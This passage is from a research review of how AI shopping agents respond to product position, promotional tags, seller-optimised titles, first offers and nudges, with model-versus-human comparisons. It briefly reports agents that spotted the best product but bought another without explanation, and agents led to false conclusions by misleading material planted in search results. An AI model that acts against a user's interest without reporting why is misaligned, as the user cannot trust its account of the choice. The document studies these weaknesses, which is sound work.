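Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES to measure position bias alongside other influences. The agent sees a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers tell it that the user has no particular requirements and that it should buy whatever would suit a typical person. Before each run, the software shuffles the products and randomly changes their prices, ratings and review counts. It also assigns three tags at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that only a few items remain. Three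 models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices across eight product categories.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, which estimates from many choices how much each feature counted. It gives product j in run i a utility:

U_ij = position_ij + tags_ij + β_price ln(price_ij) + β_rating rating_ij + β_reviews ln(reviews_ij) + θ_j

The probability that the agent buys the product is

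P_i(j) = exp(U_ij) / Σ_k exp(U_ik)

θ_j stands for whatever else makes the product appealing, such as its brand. The position term is the sum of a coefficient for the top row and a coefficient for the column, with the bottom row and the fourth column set to zero. The formula builds in Luce's independence condition, which language models often violate, so the coefficients are best read as averages over many choice sets.

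For Claude Sonnet 4, the top-row coefficient is 1.224. If two identical products are in the same column, everything else in their utilities cancels out, so the odds in favour of the upper one are exp(1.224), or about 3.4 to 1. This means that when the agent buys one of the two, it buys the upper one about 77% of the time. The figure is 74% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The table shows how often, based on all the position coefficients, each model would choose each place on the page if the eight products were identical. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5%.

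| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

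All three models choose options in the top row most often, as people probably would, but they differ on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the left column, which Claude chooses least often. Claude most often chooses the column that Gemini chooses least.

The same coefficients imply that a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 113% more without losing sales when the shopper is Claude, 91% more when it is GPT-4.1 and 17% more when it is Gemini. The models were roughly as sensitive to price as human shoppers are estimated to be, so they resemble people much more closely in their response to price than in their response to position.

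An "Overall Pick" tag also raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9%. The low-stock notice had little effect except on Gemini, which became less likely to buy.

### Choices with a right answer

In other ACES tests, all eight products are identical except that one is slightly cheaper or has a slightly higher rating, so it is plainly the best buy. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

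| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually did better, although Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating more often than its predecessor. The models' explanations sometimes overlooked the difference and sometimes dismissed it, for example by calling the lower price a pricing error or stating a preference for the "standard" price. Sometimes a model identified the best product but bought another without giving a reason. When the user named a colour, a brand or a budget that only one product met, all the models except the Claude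 ones chose correctly every time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfect on these tests, yet position still affected its choices when the products differed in several ways. This result fits Buchanan and Foster's objection to the rationality view, that a model can reason well and still have no stable preference.

### Plain data, updates and instructions

A model might favour part of the page because it reads screenshots badly. To test this, Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list of the same product data, the form in which shops may eventually send their catalogues to agents. Position still affected the choice. If the products were identical, Claude would choose the first about 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, but Gemini favoured third. Claude's preference changed with the layout, because on the page it had chosen the top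 left corner less often than anywhere else in the top row.

The preferences also changed over time. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. The preview version's preference was very slight. It chose the upper of two identical products 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the final version. The update also changed which products sold best. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper lost their lead to other brands, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

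Gemini's preference for the upper product grew from 59% in early August 2025 to 66% in late September, although the model's name stayed the same. Claude's and GPT-4.1's preferences barely changed over the same period.

A user might try telling the agent to ignore position. The next table shows how often each model would choose the upper of two identical products under three prompts, all tested in September. The second prompt told the agent not to be influenced by position, and the third added that the user was price sensitive.

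| Model | Default prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude or GPT-4.1, though Claude's small drop is probably real, judging by their standard errors.

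Mentioning price helped much more than these percentages suggest, because it made the models far more responsive to price. Under the default prompt, being in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude and GPT-4.1. When the prompt said the user was price sensitive, the coefficients imply that it offset a price increase of only about 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1. A position bias of this size would still decide between identical products but would rarely outweigh a real saving.

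These results also weaken the argument that following the order is sensible. Shops usually rank products by relevance or popularity, so an agent that knows nothing else has some reason to trust the ranking. That reason no longer applies when the user says to disregard position, and it doesn't justify preferring the second column to the first.

### When sellers adapt

A seller who can't buy a better position may still be able to write a title that appeals to the agent. In another ACES experiment, the researchers picked one product in each category and had GPT-4.1 act for its seller. They gave the model a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and every product's sales, and asked it to suggest a better title without inventing features. The shopping agents then chose again 200 times.

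The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, so a minority of large gains accounts for most of the average. The biggest gains exceeded 20 points. One was for a leather desk pad whose original title listed several near-synonyms for "desk pad" before mentioning "non-slip" and "waterproof". The new title was shorter, put these features near the front and added the word "large". The pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 points, compared with 5.3 for Claude and an insignificant 2.0 for Gemini, so a title that works on one model evidently may not work on another. Only one seller in each category was adapting, and some of the gains would presumably cancel out if all of them did.

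### The first offer

Options can also reach an agent one after another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, messages the ones it chooses, receives offers and pays for one. Each business's agent answers questions and makes the offers.

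The researchers first listed three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often, but a small Qwen model chose whichever was listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate when hiring contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the first proposal, but it differs from an estimate moving towards a number, because the agents mostly accepted an offer before they had another to compare it with.

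Stopping early hurts customers only when better offers are still to come. This may partly explain why customers in the same market ended up worse off when the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. The value of what customers got minus what they paid fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accept.

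Position biased GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly or moderately in ACES but not in Microsoft's search results. The ACES agents had to buy straight from the page, while agents in the Microsoft market used the list only to decide whom to contact and committed later, when offers arrived. Position may matter most when the agent commits to a choice, though the two experiments also differ in the number of options and in many other ways.

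Experiments on agents that search for information give mixed results on order. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* finds that the initial order of evidence affects final answers more when an agent has to search than when it receives all the documents at once. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) placed misleading material at the front of the search results, at the back or throughout, and agents adopted the false conclusion at almost the same rate each time (66%, 65% and 66%). Timing mattered more, with the rate between 77% and 94% when the material arrived just before the agent wrote up its findings. Agents that can stop searching at any time may favour what comes first, while those that must read everything may be more influenced by what comes last.

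### Newer models

*A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* tested 29 models on realistic choices between New York hotels, showing every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-shown hotel very close to 50% of the time. In one example, both chose a three-star hotel at $148 over a four-star one at $281, whichever came first. Google's Gemma 3 models chose the first hotel 60% to 65% of the time, while the Qwen3 models chose it only about 20% of the time. Five small models almost always chose the hotel in the same position, whatever the hotels were like.

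A consistent model chooses the same hotel in both orders, so it picks the first-shown hotel 50% of the time. A rate of 20% means that reversing the order changed the chosen hotel in at least 60% of pairs. An inconsistent model can also average 50% if it favours the first-shown hotel in some pairs and the second in others. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), which studies models that rank a whole list of recommendations, therefore measures the consistency of preferences separately from the average advantage of each position.

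Other tests also found small effects in strong models. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a position cue lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in picking the best option from 95% to 94%, and lowered the much older GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 percentage points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had models and people choose from randomly ordered lists without seeing what others had chosen. Most of the models showed little position bias, while the people showed more.

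But position has less effect on a model with strong preferences. GPT-5.4 responded more sharply to price than any other model in the hotel test. The ACES agents also responded more sharply to price when told that the user cared about money. When Allouah and colleagues extended ACES to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, they still found position effects, which varied by model. The improvement on clear-cut choices is real, but it may not extend to choices between nearly equal options.

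### How a transformer weighs early and late text

Part of the cause may lie in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer every token gathers information from other tokens, weighting some more than others. This process is called attention. A rule called the causal mask allows a token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Information from the beginning of a text therefore has more routes to the end than information from later tokens.

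For a simple example of the consequence, suppose each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. The table shows how much of the last token's information comes from each of the four.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with half of each token's state carried forward | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

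After two layers, the first token has the most influence, because the tokens that the last one attends to already contain information from the first. Real transformers also carry part of each token's state forward unchanged from layer to layer. In the last row of the table, this restores the final token's influence and leaves the middle tokens with the least.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) analyzes this competition in full-sized models. It adds a third force, positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. The theory predicts broad and often U-shaped profiles of influence, which closely matched measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset. This would help explain why models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. It also means that a list with the best item at the top, which suits people, may not suit an agent.

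Position bias can arise without human habits in the training data. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes small two-layer attention networks that were trained on sequences with no position bias. The first token still became an attention sink, meaning it attracted a disproportionate share of attention. With a different mask that treated the first few tokens as a block, sinks formed on every token in the block, which suggests that the mask determines where sinks appear.

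*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that when models looked up one entry in a list of 50, uneven attention largely accounted for uneven accuracy across positions. Changing the attention mask in earlier layers also changed the pattern of attention in later ones.

The mask can't fully explain the shopping results, because models with the same kind of mask can still prefer different positions, and a model can attend closely to an option and then reject it. Positional encoding, image processing and later training could all account for the differences between GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini. Human text could also contribute, since people who write lists of recommendations often put their favourite first. That might help explain the shared preference for the top row, but it would hardly explain Claude's preference for the second column.

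## How strongly shopping agents react to nudges compared with people

An agent could have every human bias and still behave quite unlike a human shopper, because the biases could be much stronger in agents. For example, a cue might sway one person in ten but nearly every agent. Comparing the strength of their reactions requires giving people and models the same choices, and few experiments have done this.

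### A game with hidden prizes

Cherep and colleagues based their description of agents as "hypersensitive" on a game that other researchers had already run with people. The player sees a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket. The table shows how many points each prize is worth but hides how many of each prize a basket holds. The player usually loses 2 points for each cell they reveal. They then pick a basket and keep its total value, with the points lost on reveals deducted.

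| Invented example | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize A, worth 3 points | 9 | 2 |
| Prize B, worth 10 points | 5 | 5 |
| Prize C, worth 17 points | 4 | 8 |
| Total value | 145 | 192 |

A sensible player would start with prize C, which matters most. Revealing both cells in that row uses 4 points, and choosing Basket 2 then earns 188.

Some rounds began with the offer of a default, the basket with the most prizes, whatever they were worth. In the example, the default is Basket 1, which has 18 prizes to Basket 2's 15 but is worth less. Over many rounds, however, the default is a better choice than a random basket. People ended up with this basket in 51% of rounds when the game did not offer it as the default and 88% when it did. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), the published version of the research, tested 14 models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3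 Haiku and o3 Mini took the default every time.

These models complied with the nudge more than people did, but not several times more. The baseline was about 50%, so no effect could exceed 50 percentage points, and the nudge moved people by 37. Complying was not a mistake on average, since the 2025 version reports that the models that always took the default earned 179.5 points a round, while people earned 175.

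Suggestions are a better test of excessive compliance because the game picked the suggested basket at random. It also revealed that basket's largest cell for free, which gave players some reason to consider it. People took 35% of early suggestions, meaning those that came before they had chosen. In the 2025 version, the models' rates ranged from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. This compliance lowered the models' scores. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about 171 points, as much as people did. With early suggestions, no model in that version averaged more than 159, while people still earned 172.

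The timing of the suggestion also mattered more to some models than to people. When the suggestion came after a first choice, people accepted it 25% of the time, and many models accepted it 42% to 77% of the time. But o3 Mini accepted these late suggestions 7% of the time, although it accepted early ones more often than people did.

In the third test, the game highlighted one row by deducting 1 point per reveal there and 3 points elsewhere. When the highlighted row was not the most valuable one, people started with it 57% of the time, while eight of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time. Saving points is a real incentive, so this test only partly measures responses to presentation.

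o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults, suggestions or highlighting. "Hypersensitive" therefore describes many of the older and smaller models, but not language models in general.

Some models also benefited from useful help. In a final test, the game revealed six cells in advance. People earned 163 points when all six were chosen at random and 175 when a model of human decision-making chose three of them to be as useful as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 157 to 176, but GPT-4o Mini stayed below 140 whichever cells were revealed.

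### Altered shop pages

Cherep, Maes and Singh then studied choices between products instead of baskets. With three colleagues, they built ABxLab, software that intercepts each web page and edits it before an agent reads it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models in a simulated online shop.

Each trial began with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and an instruction to put the best product in the cart. The products were in the same category, their customer ratings were at most 10 percentage points apart, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. In two thirds of the trials, the software added one of ten sentences under one product's title. These included "This product is a best seller!", a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a warning that the customer could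 not return the product.

Each model made 1,500 choices, covering 50 product pairs, ten sentences and three versions of each page (no sentence, sentence on the first product, sentence on the second). The researchers then repeated the experiment with pairs that had identical ratings, and again after making the prices within each of those pairs equal. For comparison, 30 people recruited online made 50 choices each, all using the original, unmatched pairs.

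The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. A negative number means the feature lowered that chance. The nudge column reverses the sign for the two discouraging sentences, so a positive number always means the sentence shifted the agent's choices in the intended direction.

| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, ratings and prices equal |
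|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

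Most models seem to have chosen by rating if the ratings differed, by price if they didn't, and by the added sentence if neither helped. For example, o3 favoured the cheaper product by 15 points when ratings could differ and by 83 points when they were equal. The added sentence shifted its choices by 8 points on ordinary pairs and by 48 when nothing else distinguished the products. The size of a difference mattered much less than its direction. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut changed few choices.

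The order in which agents saw the products also had a significant effect on more models when ratings and prices were equal (13 of 17) than on the original pairs (four of 17). Of those 13, 12 favoured the product they saw second, by 14 to 51 points. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always bought the first product it saw, whatever the ratings and prices. The researchers had told the agents to visit every tab before choosing, so agents that have to read everything may favour what they read last. But the second product was also always in the left-hand tab, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from that of tab position. In a smaller test with three products, all six models chose the first-listed product less often than the others, by 16 to 37 points.

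The researchers also gave six models a one-sentence description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or one saying that the user distrusts expert recommendations. When the user valued expert recommendations, the agents chose the nudged product almost every time and largely stopped responding to price and rating. A person who asks a friend to buy highly rated headphones presumably still expects the friend to look at the price. When the user distrusted experts, the nudges had almost no effect and occasionally backfired.

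### Are agents several times more biased?

According to *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, agents are often three to more than ten times as susceptible to nudges as people. The average size of the effect across the four features, ignoring direction, was about 7 points for people and 13 to 31 points for the models.

Most of this gap comes from ratings. Across all 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chances by an average of 48 points, nearly ten times the human figure. A lower price raised them by 22 points, a little over twice as much as for people, and nudges by 15 points, about one and a half times as much. But nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did.

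Following ratings and prices is not in itself an error, since a user who asks only for the best product would probably be glad to get the better-rated or cheaper of two similar ones. If those two features are left out, the average effect of order and nudges is about 15 points for the models and 7 for people. Even that comparison counts some useful information as bias. Free shipping and a free second item are worth money, a customer may well want to return a product, and a real Wirecutter recommendation is evidence of quality.

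The human figures are also imprecise, and only the effect of nudges was statistically significant. The estimated effect of a lower price was 9.4 points, but since it fell short of significance, its margin of error is roughly 9 points or more. A lower price may therefore have almost no effect on people or nearly as large an effect as on the average model. This makes the ratios between model and human effects uncertain too, and a ratio of ten is not meaningful if the human effect might be zero.

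The comparison is also difficult because the 30 people have different tastes. Someone who dislikes on-ear headphones won't buy a pair just because it has a badge, and someone else's preference for them pulls the average the other way. Each model is a single chooser making 1,500 decisions, and the researchers set its temperature to 0.1 where possible, which is low enough to make a slight preference look like a fixed rule. Low temperature is only part of the explanation, because the agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, and OpenAI's reasoning models still favoured the higher-rated product by 37 to 81 points at temperature 1.

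The researchers reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that their human figures are consistent with larger studies of real behaviour. In a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, an extra half star raised a product's sales by about 5%, and reviews of nudges typically find average effects of 6% to 9%. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are not directly comparable with theirs, and that some experiments with two options have found much larger order effects in people, of around 30%.

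They also argue that ratings don't deserve so much trust, because research has found that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly. One headset in their example had a rating of 70% based on two reviews. An agent that chooses between products because such ratings differ by a few points is following a crude rule, even if the rule is usually right. Agents respond to the offer of a free second item in a similarly crude way. On the original pairs, the offer raised a product's chances of being chosen by 42 points for consumables such as cheese, and by 37 points for durable goods such as mirrors and video projectors, even though few people need a second one.

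In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep says that software might detect and remove malicious instructions, but "nudges will always exist". Even a moderate response to them would therefore matter. Cherep also acknowledges that the effects may differ outside a controlled game.

The reply supports a narrower claim than the original. Most of these agents follow simple signals more rigidly than people do, and several, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, responded to nudges three to four times as strongly as the human participants. But the largest nudge effects, of 50 to 60 points, come from product pairs with equal ratings and prices, which no human participant saw. People might also rely heavily on a "best seller" label when two products are otherwise hard to tell apart. Showing the matched pairs to a few hundred people would show whether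 they do.

Two other comparisons suggest that agents and people have similar weak points. *SusBench* (2025) tested people and five agents on dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick users into acting against their interests. Both groups fell for preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted more blatant tricks. Halimeh and colleagues studied defaults and social cues under different reasoning settings in a simulated grocery store that copies a 2021 experiment on human shoppers, so their results can also be compared fairly directly with those for people.

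Even when every cue shifts a model's choices in the same direction as people's, the relative strength of the cues can differ. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models, like people, choose a premium product more often when the purchase is for pleasure than when it is practical. Every model did, and the average model chose the premium product more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the premium share by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people.

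### Putting a price on a cue

If two sales phrases each make a model choose the promoted product every time, the experimenter cannot tell from choice rates whether one phrase is much stronger. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this by measuring a phrase's effect in money. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, add a phrase to one, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the phrase's price-equivalent.

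Formally, let S(g) be the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the phrase when that product costs a fraction g more than the other. The average covers all product pairs, both orders and both assignments of the phrase. Then

price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The researchers tested eight premiums from 0% to 26% and drew a straight line between the two results on either side of a 50% share. In an invented example, the share is 54% at a 12% premium and 27% at an 18% premium. The line falls 27 points over 6 points of premium, so it reaches 50% at a premium of 12 + 6 × 4/27, or about 12.9%.

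GPT-4o, the main model in the audit, actually produced this result with headphones and the phrase "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, it recommended the product with the phrase in all 144 trials. The price-equivalent for all six pairs of headphones combined was 12.9%, which would be about $17 on a $130 pair. The one pair that did cost $130 had a price-equivalent of 10%, or $13, and another pair's was above 26%.

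| Sentence added to one product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A note that each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." (or coffee experts) | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
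| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

The choice rates in the table are for headphones. Six sentences in the full set won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Even a note about a serial number won 99% of the time, which would look like overwhelming influence in an ordinary experiment, yet it was worth only about $2.60 on a $130 product. The effects of nudges on ABxLab's matched pairs may be large partly because a very weak reason can decide a choice when there is no other.

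GPT-4o did respond to the meaning of the sentences. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% of the price, while one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%.

For most of these sentences, the price-equivalent reflects both information and persuasion, because sales figures and expert opinions can be evidence of quality. The last row of the table isolates the effect of wording. Both products had the same return rate, and the model could see both descriptions at once, yet the favourable wording was worth about $29 on a $130 product. GPT-4o did not respond to a change of numerical format, such as "25%" instead of "1 in 4", so the effect seems to come from whether the wording was positive or negative.

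The favourable return-rate wording also shows why choice rates can rank cues wrongly. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with this wording 72% of the time, against 95% for the low-stock notice, yet the wording was worth about 14 times as much in price terms. One reason is that it made GPT-4o much less responsive to price. Each 1% increase in price cut the odds of choosing a product by about two thirds without any added sentence, but by only about a tenth with the return-rate wording.

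A price-equivalent therefore depends on both the cue's appeal and the model's sensitivity to price. In the simplest case it is the first divided by the second, so a model that ignores prices will have a very large price-equivalent even for a weak cue. The second column below shows price sensitivity measured directly, with two identical products and no added sentences.

| Model | Picks the dearer of two identical products, 10% price gap | Best-seller claim, 10,000 customers | Favourable return-rate wording | First place in the list |
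|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | over 110% | at least 80% |

Amazon's Nova Micro barely responds to price, so its figures are a poor measure of how persuasive the sentences are. The differences between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B are more informative, because all three almost always reject the more expensive of two identical products. The same return-rate wording was worth 22.3% to one, 7.6% to another and nothing to the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 even avoided products with the low-stock notice, choosing them only 19% of the time at equal prices. These differences favour the machine-specific view, but the audit had no human participants,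 so it cannot show which model is closest to people.

The exact percentages are also less certain than they look, because rewording the request to the model changed the strongest price-equivalents by up to about 8 points and each category had only six product pairs. The ranking of the four claims about sales was stable for GPT-4o, so the audit is more useful for comparing cues within one model than for estimating the exact price-equivalent of any one cue.

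The last column of the table measures the effect of list order in the same way, by raising the price of the first of two identical products until the model chose it half the time. For GPT-4o, this took an increase of only 1%, or $1.30 on a $130 product. Allouah and colleagues found a much larger effect in ACES, where a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. However, the ACES products differed in brand, rating and reviews, and when they were identical except for price, Claude Sonnet 4 almost always found the cheapest. A small price difference can outweigh position, as it can the note about the serial number, when the products are otherwise alike. Position may matter much more when the products differ in several ways. The same could be true of the sales phrases, since Buecheler and colleagues measured all their effects on closely matched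 pairs.

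## Whether larger models, more reasoning or better instructions reduce the biases

As models improve, their biases largely fade on questions that have a correct answer, as the rationality view predicts. They fade much less reliably on questions of preference, and most delegated choices depend at least partly on preference.

### Sixteen classic questions

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 16 classic questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. They tested a large model, a smaller model of the same generation and an older model from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each model answered every question 100 times.

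The researchers scored an answer about beliefs as rational if it followed the laws of probability. An answer about preferences was rational if it fitted expected utility theory, in which a chooser values each final outcome and weights it by its probability. They scored an answer as human-like if it departed from these standards in the way most people do, and as "other" if it was neither rational nor human-like.

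In one preference question, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a separate scenario, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues scored taking the certain option both times as the rational answer. They would score gambling both times as "other", although those choices would be just as consistent.

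The table shows how often the four large models gave the rational answer to nine of the questions.

| Type | Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The $1,000 and $2,000 scenarios | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Preference | Accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100? | 100% | 34% | 12% | 100% |
| Preference | Drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator? On a $125 one? | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
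| Preference | $100 today or $110 tomorrow? $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31? | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Preference | Bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or on one with an unknown mix? | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Belief | Which hospital has more days when over 60% of babies are boys, one with 45 births a day or one with 15? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Belief | Is Linda, a former student activist, more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
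| Belief | How likely is tails after a coin has landed heads? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Belief | An anchoring question from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper | 100% | 43% | 100% | 0% |

All four models showed an inconsistent preference on the urn question. They always bet on the urn with the known mix, whether the prize was for drawing red or black. Avoiding the unknown urn makes sense if it probably holds fewer than 50 balls of the winning color, but an urn of 100 red and black balls cannot hold fewer than 50 of each. The hospital question, by contrast, has a calculable answer. The small hospital has more of the unusual days because small samples vary more.

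Newer models were 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to answer preference questions rationally, but 41 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. Similarly, large models were 33 points less likely than smaller ones of the same generation to answer rationally on preferences and 24 points more likely to do so on beliefs. Newer models were also about 27 points more likely to give human-like answers to preference questions. The increase for larger models was about 22 points and not statistically significant, so there is weaker evidence that size itself makes preferences more human-like than that it makes them less rational.

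Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback and greater computing power may explain this split, but the models could also be recalling text they were trained on. Textbooks that discuss the Linda question give the correct answer, while those that discuss the urns mostly report what people choose. A model that had learned both passages well would give rational answers to the first question and human-like answers to the second. The researchers kept the original questions almost word for word, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

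The comparison by size is also imperfect because it treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o came out later and scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test. With six preference questions and four model families, one unusual pair can noticeably affect the average.

Results were partly similar on a less familiar task, in which six models predicted the next values of a noisy series from a chart. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If the last value is 50 and the fraction is 0.2, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to overestimate how much of the past carries over, so they might forecast 30. The three smaller models made this mistake. The three larger ones were close to the best forecast one step ahead, but made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. Explaining how the series worked made their forecasts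 more biased, though the same information had no effect on people.

Larger models also seem less influenced by the order of options. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gave seven models two-option questions in random order, so a model unaffected by order would choose option A about half the time. The Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters chose it 21% of the time, and the one with 14 billion chose it 51%. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answers to US law school admission questions changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for leading models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests noise more than a preference for one position. These questions have correct answers, so the findings may not apply to shopping, where position matters most when no option is clearly best.

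### Reasoning models and risky choices

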